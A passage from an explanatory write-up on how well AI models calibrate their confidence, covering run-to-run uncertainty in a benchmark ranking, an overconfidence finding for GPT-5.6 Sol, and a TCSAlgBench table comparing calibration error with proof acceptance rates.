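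The ranking at the top is uncertain. The standard deviation of the Brier score between runs was 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini, and a different set of 200 questions could easily change their order. The human result comes from one person, so it is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

### Models released since

Two papers from September 2026 include newer models, but they use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be added to the ConfidenceBench ranking. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in factual answers from 0 to 100. In the test's clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for 123 answers. Those ratings averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's ratings were spread more widely over the scale.

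*TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove 398 results in theoretical computer science and state their confidence while writing each proof. A separate verifier accepted or rejected each proof. The paper measures calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and acceptance, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

| Model and effort setting | Calibration error | Proofs accepted |
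|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 19.1% | 10.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest error, but the verifier accepted only about nine of its proofs. A model that gave every proof a confidence of 2% would score just as well without being able to tell which proofs would be accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have got its error of 4.3% by giving every proof a confidence of zero, which would have produced an error of 15.6%.
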